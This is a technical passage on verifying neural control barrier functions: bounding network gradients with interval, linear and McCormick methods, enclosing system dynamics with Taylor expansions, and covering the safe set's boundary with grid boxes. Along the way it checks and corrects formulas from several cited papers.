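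- the lower limit D_low·q_low if q_low ≥ 0, and D_high·q_low if q_low < 0;
- the upper limit D_high·q_high if q_high ≥ 0, and D_low·q_high if q_high < 0.

Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the limits in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them.

To complete the example, add a second neuron to the second layer, with the input z₂ = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂) + 1, and let

φ = 3ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 2.

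The z₂ neuron is always on, and the forward pass showed that the z₁ neuron is always off. The gradient of φ with respect to each first-layer output is therefore 3·0 + 1·1 = 1. Both first-layer neurons are unstable, so the gradient passed back through each lies in [0, 1]. The derivative with respect to x₁ is the sum of these two gradients, which has the exact range [0, 2], and the derivative with respect to x₂ is their difference, which has the exact range [−1, 1].

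If the verifier had used interval arithmetic in the forward pass, it would have left the z₁ neuron undecided. The gradient with respect to each first-layer output would then be 3·[0, 1] + 1 = [1, 4], and the final bounds would be [0, 8] and [−4, 4], four times as wide as they are when the neuron is decided.

### Why the bounds contain no x

The backward pass never used x₁ or x₂. In a ReLU network, the state affects the gradient only by turning neurons on and off. Over a region, the verifier replaces each neuron's derivative with 0, 1 or [0, 1], and none of these depends on where in the region the state is. The last layer's weights, where the pass starts, do not depend on the state either. The result is a pair of constant vectors,

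d_low ≤ ∇φ(x) ≤ d_high for every x in the region.

Hu and colleagues write the bounds as linear functions of x and observe that the coefficient of x is always zero, so the bounds are constant. They define d_low and d_high as the exact minimum and maximum of each entry of the gradient. Finding these values would require searching the on and off patterns that occur in the region, whereas the backward pass gives bounds that may be looser. Constant bounds simplify the later multiplication by the dynamics because only one of the two factors varies with x.

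The disadvantage is that constants do not show where in the region each slope occurs. The slope in v of the cart's four-neuron network changes from 1 to 2 at 5 m/s, but a verifier working on a box from 4 to 6 m/s has to allow either slope at any speed in that range.

Sloped lines can bound a ReLU's derivative. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, for example, its derivative is at most 1 + z. This is tighter than the constant bound of 1 when the neuron is off but looser when it is on, rising to 2 at z = 1. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Vertovec and colleagues uses such lines for ReLU.

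The interval [0, 1] also covers creases, where a neuron's input is zero. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang et al., 2022) fixes a neuron's derivative at 0 or 1 only if its input stays strictly on one side of zero, so the bounds remain correct when a region ends exactly at a crease.

### The cost of treating neurons as independent

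With k unstable neurons, the backward pass allows all 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, including those that no state in the region produces. For example, the cart's network contains the terms ReLU(−d) − ReLU(d), which add up to −d, so their slope in d is −1 everywhere. But over a box that contains d = 0, both neurons are unstable and each contributes [−1, 0], so the verifier computes a sum of [−2, 0]. A slope of −2 would require both neurons to be on, which is impossible because one is on only when the cart is on one side of the wall (d < 0) and the other only when it is on the opposite side (d > 0).

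A smaller box does not help as long as it contains d = 0, because both neurons stay unstable. In a trained network, two creases rarely coincide exactly, so splitting the box usually separates them.

Another weakness of the interval recursion is that it can treat one neuron as if it were several. In the two-variable network, let x₁ run from 1.5 to 2 instead. Both first-layer neurons are now always on, and z₁ = 2x₁ − 3.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the z₁ neuron is unstable. The gradient with respect to each first-layer output lies in [1, 4]. The two gradients are equal at every state because both outputs feed the second layer with the same weights. The difference between the gradients is therefore zero, and φ does not depend on x₂ in this region. The interval recursion, however, subtracts [1, 4] from [1, 4] and gets [−3, 3].

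Shi and colleagues solve this by treating the backward pass as a second network and running linear bound propagation on it. They write each gradient entry as a linear function of the entries one layer later, and substitute numbers only at the end. In the example, the derivative with respect to x₂ is the first output's gradient minus the second's. Both gradients are the same expression when written in terms of the second layer, so their difference is exactly zero.

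Unstable neurons need lines here too. Let q be the gradient entry that reaches an unstable neuron, with q between L and U. The neuron multiplies q by something between 0 and 1, so the product lies between min(q, 0) and max(q, 0). If q cannot change sign, one of these limits is q and the other is 0, and both are already linear. If L < 0 < U, the upper limit max(q, 0) is itself a ReLU, so the line from the forward pass applies again. The lower limit has a matching line, and together they give

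[−L/(U − L)]·(q − U) ≤ D·q ≤ [U/(U − L)]·(q − L).

For q between −1.5 and 1.5, the two lines are 0.5q − 0.75 and 0.5q + 0.75, which are 1.5 apart. Interval arithmetic would give the range −1.5 to 1.5, a gap of 3. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter at this step. The final bounds still contain no x, because the linear functions ultimately depend only on the last layer's fixed weights.

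### Where the method came from

Shi and colleagues developed the backward pass before it was used on barrier functions. They wanted to compute local Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change within a small region. An upper bound on the size of the gradient gives such a constant. They show that RecurJac, an earlier algorithm that also bounds the gradient recursively, is a special case of their method that uses interval bounds instead of linear bounds whenever a gradient entry can change sign.

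Their measurements indicate how much undecided neurons can loosen the bound. On a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, their average bound on the Lipschitz constant was 688, compared with 1,091 for RecurJac. Spending up to a minute splitting cases by whether individual neurons were on or off lowered their bound to 397, so at least two-fifths of the 688 was slack. However, choosing the best line at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest final bound. On one small network of depth 2, the exact value was 15.42, RecurJac's bound was 15.45, and theirs was 16.00 before splitting.

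When Shi and colleagues split on a neuron, they leave out an interval of about 10⁻⁹ on each side of zero, so that the neuron's derivative is exactly 0 in one case and exactly 1 in the other. This makes little difference to a Lipschitz constant, but it could be a mistake for a barrier function with a control input. The omitted interval contains the crease, where the condition can fail even though it holds on both sides, as in the diamond example.

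The same bounds can prove that a function is monotonic. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, and checked whether the prediction always rose with age when the other inputs stayed fixed. They proved this for 40% of the people they tested, compared with 32% using RecurJac's bounds. A barrier verifier does a similar check when it tests whether a control coefficient keeps the same sign throughout a region.

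### Networks with smooth activations

A network can use tanh instead of ReLU. Its output is then differentiable everywhere, so there are no creases to handle and the theorem of Ames and colleagues applies directly. The gradient is harder to bound, however, because no neuron contributes an exact 0 or 1 over a region. The derivative,

tanh′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z),

equals 1 at z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. For inputs between −1 and 1, it runs from 0.42 to 1.

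A verifier can use these two numbers in the backward pass in the same way as [0, 1] for ReLU. Alternatively, it can bound the derivative by lines, as Vertovec and colleagues do. They take the slope of the line that joins the two ends of the derivative's graph, then shift that line down until it lies below the graph and up until it lies above. For inputs between 0 and 1, this gives approximately

1 − 0.58z ≤ tanh′(z) ≤ 1.09 − 0.58z.

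These lines are 0.09 apart, while the constants for the same interval, 0.42 and 1, are 0.58 apart. The lines have no advantage between −1 and 1, where the derivative has the same value at both ends, so they are horizontal and equal the constants.

For a network with one hidden layer, these lines are almost enough to bound the gradient. Each gradient entry is a weighted sum of the neurons' derivatives, and a weighted sum of linear bounds is linear. With more layers, the gradient contains products of derivatives from different layers. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the verifier must replace it with linear bounds.

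### McCormick relaxation

McCormick relaxation, which dates from 1976, gives linear bounds on the product of two quantities when each has known limits. Let p lie between p_low and p_high, and q between q_low and q_high. Neither p − p_low nor q − q_low can be negative, so

(p − p_low)(q − q_low) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and moving everything except pq to the right gives a lower bound:

pq ≥ p_low·q + q_low·p − p_low·q_low.

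The product (p_high − p)(q_high − q) cannot be negative either, which gives a second lower bound:

pq ≥ p_high·q + q_high·p − p_high·q_high.

For the upper bounds, take one distance from a lower limit and one from an upper limit. From (p − p_low)(q_high − q) ≥ 0 and (p_high − p)(q − q_low) ≥ 0 it follows that

pq ≤ p_low·q + q_high·p − p_low·q_high,

pq ≤ p_high·q + q_low·p − p_high·q_low.

All four bounds are linear in p and q. Suppose p and q both lie between 0.42 and 1. When both equal 0.71, their product is about 0.50. At that point, both lower bounds are 0.42 and both upper bounds are 0.59, whereas interval arithmetic only shows that the product is between 0.18 and 1.

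Since both lower bounds are valid, any weighted average of them is valid too. Vertovec and colleagues use such an average with a user-chosen weight η, which they set to ½ in all their tests. They suggest that optimising η could give tighter results.

An equally weighted average of the lower bounds can be loose. In the example, it is 0.71(p + q) − 0.59, which falls to about 0.01 at p = q = 0.42. The true product there is 0.18, which the first lower bound matches.

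### Combining the layers

Theorem 6 in Vertovec and colleagues' paper states that these steps produce linear bounds on the whole gradient,

Π_low·x + π_low ≤ ∇φ(x) ≤ Π_high·x + π_high,

for every x in the region. Its proof is the construction itself. For each layer, the verifier bounds the activation's derivatives by lines in that layer's input and multiplies them by the weights. This gives bounds on the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The gradient is the product of these Jacobians, and the verifier builds it up from the last layer to the first.

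The verifier has to express two neighbouring Jacobians in terms of the same variable before it can multiply them. The later layer's input is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's activations, plus a bias. The verifier replaces those activations with their linear bounds from the forward pass, which turns the later layer's bounds into functions of the earlier layer's input. It then applies McCormick relaxation to each product of entries. The result still contains Jacobian entries, so the verifier replaces each with its lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

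When the verifier reaches the first layer, that layer's input is exactly W₁x + b₁, so the bounds become functions of x. The verifier can process many regions at once on a graphics processor because the steps are the same for every region.

A network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers shows what this achieves. Let φ = tanh(tanh(x)), with x between 0 and 1. Its derivative, tanh′(tanh(x))·tanh′(x), falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = 1. With η = ½ and exact limits on the two factors, the construction gives approximately

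0.85 − 0.76x ≤ φ′(x) ≤ 1.13 − 0.75x.

| | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| x = 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

At each x, the two lines bounding the derivative are less than 0.3 apart, while constant bounds would be 0.25 and 1, which are 0.75 apart. But if the verifier reduces the lines to one pair of numbers for the whole region, it gets 0.09 and 1.13, which are looser than the constant bounds. The lines are therefore only useful if the next calculation keeps x as a variable.

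Two of the printed formulas would make the bounds unsound if a program followed them literally. The first rewrites a later layer's derivative in terms of the earlier layer. When the line bounding the derivative from below slopes down, as it does for positive inputs to tanh, a lower bound on the derivative requires the upper bound on the neuron's input, but the printed formula always uses the lower bound. For example, if the input can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the line 1 − 0.58z guarantees a derivative of only 0.54. Using the input's lower limit gives 0.88, which is too high to be a lower bound because the true derivative at 0.8 is 0.56.

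The second concerns the lower line for tanh itself when the input can be negative or positive. The paper uses the tangent at the left end of the interval, which isn't always a lower bound. Between −0.5 and 2, for example, that tangent reaches 1.50 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.96. The line joining the two ends of the graph would be correct on that interval. All of the paper's tests use tanh, so anyone who relies on the results should check how the released program handles both cases.

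### LightCROWN

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, propose a simpler method called LightCROWN, which bounds the derivative of each neuron's activation with constants instead of lines. The forward pass gives the interval of the neuron's input, and LightCROWN computes the exact minimum and maximum of the derivative over that interval, which are the best possible constants.

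If the input interval of a tanh contains zero, the maximum derivative is 1 and the minimum is at the endpoint further from zero. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the maximum is at the endpoint nearer zero and the minimum is at the other. For example, the derivative lies between 0.07 and 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 2.

For other smooth activations, the derivative's extremes can only occur at the ends of the interval or where the second derivative is zero. LightCROWN evaluates the derivative at those points and takes the smallest and largest values. This takes little computation because common activations have only a few such points. The verifier then feeds these ranges into the same interval recursion it would use for ReLU, and again gets gradient bounds that do not depend on x. In the tanh(tanh(x)) example, given exact input ranges, this produces the constants 0.25 and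 1.

In the LightCROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues compare this approach with CROWN-based programs that use generic linear relaxations of the activations and their derivatives. They also compare it with Vertovec and colleagues' method, which, unlike LightCROWN, requires setting extra parameters such as η. Shi and colleagues used a similar idea earlier, in an appendix that extends their method beyond ReLU by replacing [0, 1] with the range of the activation's derivative. But they then bound the product of the derivative and the incoming gradient with lines, which preserves the cancellations that the interval recursion loses.

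For a single neuron, the exact range is the tightest possible pair of constant bounds. LightCROWN's final gradient bounds can still equal CROWN's, as the horizontal lines for tanh′ between −1 and 1 illustrate, so the LightCROWN paper's claim that they are strictly tighter does not follow. In a few of the paper's tests, LightCROWN verified slightly fewer regions than the CROWN baseline. Tighter bounds alone cannot cause this, since a region that passes with loose bounds also passes with tighter ones inside them. The two programs probably differ in some other way.

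The networks in those tests all have a single hidden layer. Over a box, the range of each hidden neuron's input can be computed exactly, so LightCROWN's range for the neuron's derivative is exact too. The only slack in the gradient bounds comes from treating the neurons as independent. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how much the interval recursion loosens the bounds in deeper networks.

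The recursion also assumes that no activation has a negative derivative. This is true of tanh and sigmoid but not of Swish, which the paper also lists as supported. Swish is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, and its derivative falls to about −0.1. If the incoming gradient lies between 1 and 2, a derivative of −0.1 can make the product as low as −0.2, but the printed formula gives a lower bound of −0.1. The error cannot occur with one hidden layer, because the incoming gradient is then a fixed weight. In a deeper Swish network, the program would have to compare all four products of the gradient's limits and the derivative's limits.

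## Combining the gradient with the system's dynamics

After bounding the gradient over a region, the verifier must bound the state's velocity over the same region, and then bound φ̇, the product of the gradient and the velocity. If the verifier has already chosen one control u for the region, as described earlier, the velocity is F(x) = f(x) + g(x)u, which depends only on the state x.

### Enclosing the dynamics between two linear functions

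If the system is linear, as the cart is, then F is also linear and the verifier can use it directly. But most machines have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a car moving at speed s with heading θ has velocity (s cos θ, s sin θ).

Hu and colleagues enclose each entry of F with a first-order Taylor expansion. They pick a state x₀ in the region, take the tangent there, and bound the remainder R, which is the gap between the tangent and the true function:

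Fᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x₀) + ∇Fᵢ(x₀)ᵀ(x − x₀) + Rᵢ(x), with |Rᵢ(x)| ≤ ½Mᵢ‖x − x₀‖².

Here Mᵢ is an upper bound on the curvature of Fᵢ in the region, measured by the spectral norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Shifting the tangent up by the largest possible remainder gives a linear upper bound F_high(x), and shifting it down by the same amount gives a linear lower bound F_low(x).

The remainder shrinks with the square of the region's size. At a distance r from x₀, the slope of Fᵢ can differ from the tangent's slope by at most Mᵢr. Integrating that difference from x₀ gives an error of at most ½Mᵢr². If the verifier halves every side of a region, the remainder falls to a quarter of its size.

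For the car, the remainder is already small on Hu and colleagues' default grid, where each cell covers 0.2 m in each position coordinate and about 0.157 radians of heading. At a speed of 1 m/s, s cos θ depends only on the heading, and its second derivative is at most 1 in magnitude. The heading is at most about 0.0785 radians from the centre of the cell, so the remainder is at most ½ × 0.0785², or about 0.003 m/s.

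The general formula in Hu and colleagues' appendix would give 0.052 for the same cell. It uses the full diagonal of the box, including the position dimensions, although the car's velocity does not depend on its position. Their program instead uses a library for Taylor expansions with guaranteed remainders.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to tighten the bounds on the remainder. If a function is convex over the region, for example, its tangent never lies above it, so the remainder is never negative and is largest at one end of the interval. For x² between 1 and 2, expanded around 1.5, the general formula bounds the remainder between −0.25 and 0.25, while the convexity rule narrows this to between 0 and 0.25.

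The matching rule for concave functions also handles √x down to x = 0, where the second derivative is infinite and the general formula gives no finite bound. On an interval from 0 to w, the remainder shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √w, so halving the interval divides it by only about 1.4.

For a nested expression such as sin(x²), the verifier computes the remainder by multiplying the inner function's remainder by the slope of the outer function, then adding the outer function's own remainder. For sine and cosine, it can also cut off any part of the bound that falls outside −1 to 1.

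Vertovec and colleagues use the same expansion over simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), centred on the average of the vertices. They enclose f and g separately instead of enclosing their sum for a fixed control. Their printed remainder formula contains the factor (J(x − c))², where c is the centre and J is the gradient of f at c. For f = x² expanded around zero, J is zero, so the formula gives a remainder of zero, although the true remainder reaches 1 between −1 and 1. The formula makes sense if J is the gradient of an inner expression, such as the x² in sin(x²), which may be what the program computes.

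### Bounding the product

Hu and colleagues state the next step as a general problem, which is to find linear bounds on the inner product of two vector functions of x (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The functions have the same number of entries, and each entry lies between two known linear functions. This is awkward because the product of two linear functions is quadratic.

For a ReLU network the problem is easier, since the bounds on the gradient are constants. Consider one entry of the gradient, p, and the matching entry of the velocity, q. The verifier knows that

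p_low ≤ p ≤ p_high and q_low(x) ≤ q ≤ q_high(x),

where the limits on p are numbers and the limits on q are linear functions of x. It needs an upper bound on pq.

Write [z]₊ for max(z, 0) and [z]₋ for min(z, 0), so that p = [p]₊ + [p]₋. A positive p makes the product largest when q is as large as possible, and a negative p makes it largest when q is as small as possible. Therefore

pq ≤ [p]₊q_high + [p]₋q_low.

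The verifier does not know p exactly, but [p]₊ lies between [p_low]₊ and [p_high]₊. If q_high is positive, the worst case is the largest value of [p]₊, and if q_high is negative, it is the smallest. This gives

[p]₊q_high ≤ [p_high]₊[q_high]₊ + [p_low]₊[q_high]₋.

The same reasoning applies to [p]₋, which lies between [p_low]₋ and [p_high]₋:

[p]₋q_low ≤ [p_high]₋[q_low]₊ + [p_low]₋[q_low]₋.

Adding the two right-hand sides gives the bound on one entry. In Theorem 2, Hu and colleagues sum these bounds over all entries and add αφ(x). If the total is at most zero at every x in the region, the chosen control satisfies the derivative condition throughout that region. If this is true for every region in a set that covers the boundary, the condition holds on the whole boundary.

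At least two of the four terms always vanish, depending on the sign of the gradient entry:

| Gradient entry in the region | Upper bound on pq |
|---|---|
| Never negative | p_high[q_high]₊ + p_low[q_high]₋ |
| Never positive | p_high[q_low]₊ + p_low[q_low]₋ |
| Can have either sign | p_high[q_high]₊ + p_low[q_low]₋ |

For example, if p lies between 1 and 2 and q = x, the bound is 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative.

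### Why the result is another ReLU network

The coefficients in the table are constants, and q_low and q_high are linear in x. The only other operations are [z]₊, which is ReLU(z), and [z]₋, which is −ReLU(−z). The bound on φ̇ is therefore a ReLU network with one hidden layer and at most two neurons per state variable, or at most 12 for a flying robot with six state variables. The remaining term, αφ(x), is the original network multiplied by a constant. Adding the outputs of these two networks gives a single larger ReLU network.

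The verifier now has to check whether a network's output is at most zero for every input in a box. Existing tools can do this, and Hu and colleagues use CROWN. The verifier no longer needs to compute the gradient, because the earlier steps have replaced it with constants.

The part that bounds φ̇ is convex in x because it is the sum of the table's rows, each of which is convex. Hu and colleagues do not mention this property. A convex function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so with α = 0 a verifier could find the exact maximum of the bound by evaluating it at every corner (64 in six dimensions). With α > 0, it could first replace φ with a linear upper bound from the forward pass and then do the same. The result would be at least as tight as CROWN's with the same linear bound on φ, but the number of corners doubles with each extra dimension.

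### What is gained by keeping x

Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) throughout a region and the velocity is (x, −x), with x between 1 and 2. The two contributions to φ̇ cancel, so φ̇ = 0. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 − 1 = 1, because it uses x = 2 for the first contribution and x = 1 for the second. Theorem 2 gives the exact value, x − x = 0.

With α = 0, the derivative condition requires a value of at most zero, so the symbolic bound proves it and the interval bound does not. The interval bound always equals the width of the region, so splitting the region makes the bound smaller but never brings it to zero.

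Keeping x also lets αφ(x) offset φ̇. In the river example, φ = x − 100, and the boat's velocity at full power upstream is 1 − 0.2(x − 90) between the 90 m and 100 m marks. With α = 0.2 per second,

φ̇ + αφ = 1 − 0.2(x − 90) + 0.2(x − 100) = −1

at every point between the two marks. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The largest φ̇ is 1, at the 90 m mark, and the largest αφ is 0, at the 100 m mark, so the total is 1 and the check fails. With a larger α, φ varies over the region just as much but counts for more, which is one reason interval methods lose accuracy as α grows.

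However, the symbolic bound keeps x only in the velocity and in φ. If the verifier knows only that each gradient entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the bound in the first example becomes 1.1x − 0.9x = 0.2x, which can reach 0.4. The interval bound is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. The terms in the symbolic bound still mostly cancel, but the bound is now positive.

Uncertainty about a gradient entry loosens the bound by up to the width of the entry's range multiplied by the speed in that direction. For the car at 1 m/s, an undecided neuron that widens a gradient entry's range by 0.1 can loosen the bound by 0.1, whereas the Taylor remainder loosens it by about 0.003 if the gradient entry is 1. On cells of this size, tightening the bounds on the dynamics would therefore help much less than tightening the bounds on the gradient. Hu and colleagues likewise describe splitting as essential for reducing the error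 from the gradient bounds.

### Where the formula is looser than it needs to be

Hu and colleagues write that their theorem reduces to interval arithmetic if the bounds on the velocity are plain numbers. In one case it is actually looser than that. Suppose the gradient entry lies between −1 and 2 and the velocity entry between −3 and 1. The largest possible product is 3, from −1 × −3. Interval arithmetic, which compares the products of the endpoints, finds this value exactly. The last row of the table gives

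2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5.

The first term is the worst case when both factors are positive, and the second is the worst case when both are negative. The formula adds the two, even though these cases can't occur at the same time.

With symbolic bounds on the velocity, this double counting rarely matters. Both terms are nonzero only at states where q_low(x) is negative and q_high(x) is positive, so the bounds there do not determine the sign of the velocity. The two bounds are only as far apart as the Taylor remainder requires. For example, suppose the velocity is x, known to within 0.01, with x between −3 and 1. The double counting occurs only for x between −0.01 and 0.01 and adds at most about 0.013. The largest value over the whole region is 3.01, at x = −3, where there is no double counting.

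A small change would remove the double counting. When the gradient entry can have either sign, the larger of p_high·q_high and p_low·q_low is also a valid upper bound. For any given velocity q, the product is largest either at p_high, where it is at most p_high·q_high, or at p_low, where it is at most p_low·q_low. In the example, this bound gives the exact answer of 3. The larger of two linear functions a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), so the result is still a ReLU network.

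### One linear inequality for smooth networks

Vertovec and colleagues work with smooth networks, for which their bounds on the gradient are linear functions of the state x. They apply McCormick relaxation a second time, to the product of the gradient and the dynamics, because both factors now vary with x.

Let p again be an entry of the gradient of φ and q the matching entry of f. The verifier reduces the linear bounds on p and q to constants over the region and uses these as coefficients in the two McCormick upper bounds derived earlier. It takes a weighted average of the two, then replaces p and q with their linear bounds, using the upper bound where the coefficient is positive and the lower bound where it is negative. The result is an upper bound on pq that is linear in x.

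The control term needs the same treatment, because each control coefficient is a sum of products of gradient entries and entries of g. The paper then writes the better of the two input limits as a single linear function. For that to be correct, the verifier has to settle on one limit for each input throughout the region, much as Hu and colleagues do. (The error described earlier in the paper's formula for this step is a separate problem.)

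Adding α times a linear upper bound on φ completes the derivative condition. For each region the verifier gets one inequality of the form

aᵀx + b ≤ 0,

where a is a vector and b a number. A linear function on a simplex is largest at a vertex, so in three dimensions four evaluations settle whether the inequality holds throughout.

Vertovec and colleagues combine this with the other requirements in what they call a linear surrogate. At each state in the user's safe set, either the inequality must hold or the linear lower bound on φ must be positive, which shows that the state is outside the barrier function's set. At each unsafe state, the lower bound on φ must be positive. They prove in Theorem 8 that if the surrogate holds everywhere, φ is a valid barrier function.

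Because the surrogate is an "either … or" condition, checking each vertex separately is not enough. For example, suppose a one-dimensional region runs from 0 to 1, the lower bound on φ is x − 0.6, and the inequality is x − 0.4 ≤ 0. The vertex at 0 passes because the inequality holds, and the vertex at 1 passes because the lower bound is positive, but both tests fail at x = 0.5. The verifier must either find one test that passes at every vertex or solve a small linear program to look for a state that fails both.

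### Linear or constant gradient bounds

Linear bounds on the gradient help when another part of the condition varies in the opposite direction. Take the function from the previous section, tanh(tanh(x)), whose slope for x between 0 and 1 is at most 1.13 − 0.75x. Let φ = tanh(tanh(x)) − y, and suppose that x increases at a rate of 1 and y at a rate of 1.2 − 0.7x. With the linear bound,

φ̇ ≤ 1.13 − 0.75x − (1.2 − 0.7x) = −0.07 − 0.05x,

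which is negative everywhere. The best constant bound on the slope is 1, and it gives φ̇ ≤ −0.2 + 0.7x, which rises to 0.5 at x = 1.

In other cases, constant bounds do better. Let φ = tanh(tanh(x)) and ẋ = −x, again with x between 0 and 1. The slope of φ is positive and the velocity is never positive, so φ̇ is never positive. The constant bounds of 0.25 and 1 on the slope prove this, because the first row of the table then gives φ̇ ≤ −0.25x.

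The linear bounds on the slope run from 0.09 to 1.13 over the region. The resulting McCormick bounds are −0.09x and 0.28 − 0.37x. Averaging them with equal weights, as in Vertovec and colleagues' tests, gives 0.14 − 0.23x. This average is positive near x = 0, so the region fails verification, although the bound −0.09x alone would have verified it.

A verifier for smooth networks could therefore compute both kinds of bound and accept the region if either one verifies it. The proof of Theorem 2 uses ReLU only to make the gradient bounds constant, so the constants that LightCROWN computes for tanh would work in the same formula. CROWN can bound the remaining term, αφ(x).

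### When the dynamics are not an analytic control-affine formula

Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs an analytic control-affine model. The model must be analytic because the Taylor expansion requires a formula for F and a bound on its second derivatives. It must also be control-affine, since otherwise the best control might not be at a corner of the input box.

If the input enters nonlinearly, fixing one control per region is still sound, but a control that works may be harder to find. For φ̇ = u² − 0.5 with u between −1 and 1, both endpoints give 0.5, while u = 0 gives −0.5. The safety filter would also no longer be a quadratic program.

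When no formula is available, a limit on how fast the dynamics change can replace the second derivatives. Mathiesen and colleagues show that if L is a Lipschitz constant for f over a region with centre c, each entry of f(x) lies within L·r of its value at c, where r is the largest distance from c in any one coordinate. These bounds are constants, so they lose the advantage of keeping x as a variable. Their error also shrinks only in proportion to the size of the region. For the car's velocity at 1 m/s, in the same heading cell as before, they allow an error of 0.079 m/s instead of 0.003, even when r measures only the heading.

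Engineers sometimes represent the dynamics with a neural network too, because they have no accurate formula or because the network is easier to analyse than the formula. Vertovec and colleagues note that linear bound propagation can enclose such a network in the same way as φ, although all their benchmarks use formulas. Theorem 2 would not have to change, because it only requires linear bounds on the velocity, however the verifier finds them. For a ReLU network, however, the bounds tighten more slowly near a crease, because the gap between the two lines around an undecided ReLU is proportional to the width of its input interval rather than to the square of the width.

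A proof based on these bounds covers the network's motion, which may differ from the machine's. Mathiesen and colleagues address the difference by certifying an error bound. They call a network N a neural abstraction of the dynamics f if every entry of N(x) is within ε of the matching entry of f(x) throughout a given set of states. The real system then moves as

ẋ = N(x) + d, with each entry of d between −ε and ε.

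The error d acts as a disturbance that can raise φ̇ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the derivative condition must hold for the network by at least that margin. For one two-dimensional benchmark, a simplified jet engine, Mathiesen and colleagues certified ε = 0.012. With a gradient of (1, −2), the required margin would be 0.036.

To certify ε, the program divides the states into boxes and encloses f in each one with a Taylor expansion. A network verifier then looks for a state where N could be more than ε away from some value in the enclosure. If it finds one, the program evaluates f there to check whether the error really exceeds ε. If so, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits the box further.

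They tested ten systems using networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and certified each system in under 95 seconds. The solver dReal, which works on the nonlinear formulas directly, finished only two of the ten within an hour. The largest system was a spacecraft with five state variables and two controls, and the network took the controls as additional inputs. An error bound that covers all the controls still holds when a barrier verifier fixes one of them.

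Another of their tests shows why a small average error is not enough for a barrier proof. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a two-dimensional system's motion, and its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, they certified 99.03% of the states but found two starting states, near a corner of the range, where the prediction was off by more than 0.1. A barrier proof that assumed an error of at most 0.1 everywhere would have been wrong at those states.

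These tests all compared the network with a known formula. One further test used a network as the reference, with about 4.2 million parameters, trained on simulated trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a second network with 66,947 parameters to imitate it, and used CROWN to enclose the larger one because a ReLU network has no useful second derivative. The check, with ε = 0.6 on variables that each span 60 units, took 89 hours and examined about 3.5 million boxes.

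That result relates the small network to the large one, but not to the Lorenz system. A network trained on recordings of a real robot has the same problem, because there is no formula for computing ε. One way around this is to use the Lipschitz bound, which requires an accurate measurement of the robot's velocity at the centre of every region, under the control the verifier has chosen there, and a limit on how fast the velocity can change between measurements. That limit has to come from physical knowledge of the robot, since measurements at a finite number of states cannot establish it.

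## Covering the boundary, splitting regions and handling failures

The bounds described so far apply to one region at a time. To prove the derivative condition on the whole boundary, the verifier needs a set of regions that together contain every state where φ(x) = 0. It also needs a procedure for regions where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the condition holds.

### Finding the boundary from the corners of a grid

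Hu and colleagues divide the range of each state variable into 20 equal intervals, which cuts the state space into a grid of boxes. They evaluate φ at the corners of every box and keep the boxes where φ is positive at some corners and negative at others. Since φ is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in each of these boxes.

The corner test can still discard a box that contains part of the boundary. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues assume that the boxes are small enough for φ to be monotonic in each state variable, meaning that φ only rises or only falls as that variable increases and the others stay fixed. Then φ takes its largest and smallest values at corners. From any state in the box, you can reach a corner without lowering φ by moving one variable at a time to an end of its interval, and you can reach one without raising φ in the same way. So if φ has the same sign at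 every corner, it has that sign throughout the box.

A thin obstacle shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. On the grid for the simple car model, each box is 0.2 m wide in both position coordinates. Suppose there is a narrow post at the centre of one box, and the network has learned

φ = 0.05 − |x₁| − |x₂|

there, where x₁ and x₂ are the distances from the centre in metres. At every corner φ is −0.15, so the test discards the box. But φ is positive in a small diamond around the post, and the edge of that diamond is part of the boundary. The verifier never checks whether the car can avoid crossing it. The boundary can also enter and leave a box through the same face, passing between two corners.

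Hu and colleagues' verified rate counts only the boxes that the corner test keeps, so a missed pocket would not lower it. A rate of 100% would therefore prove the condition on the whole boundary only if someone had also checked the monotonicity assumption.

The earlier gradient bounds can show when the corner test is reliable. If the bounds on every entry of ∇φ stay on one side of zero throughout a box, φ is monotonic in every variable there, so the test is reliable. Around the post, both entries range from −1 to 1, so the verifier could not rely on the corners.

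### A cover that cannot miss part of the boundary

A simpler fix is to discard a box only when bounds on φ exclude zero, meaning the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative. For the box around the post, linear bound propagation gives bounds of −0.15 and 0.05, so the verifier keeps it. This test doesn't depend on the size of the boxes or on any assumption about φ.

However, loose bounds can include zero in a box where φ is never zero. The verifier then has to check the derivative condition in a box that contains none of the boundary, and the condition may fail there even though φ is valid. Splitting the box reduces this problem because bounds on smaller boxes are usually tighter, so the verifier can discard more of these boxes.

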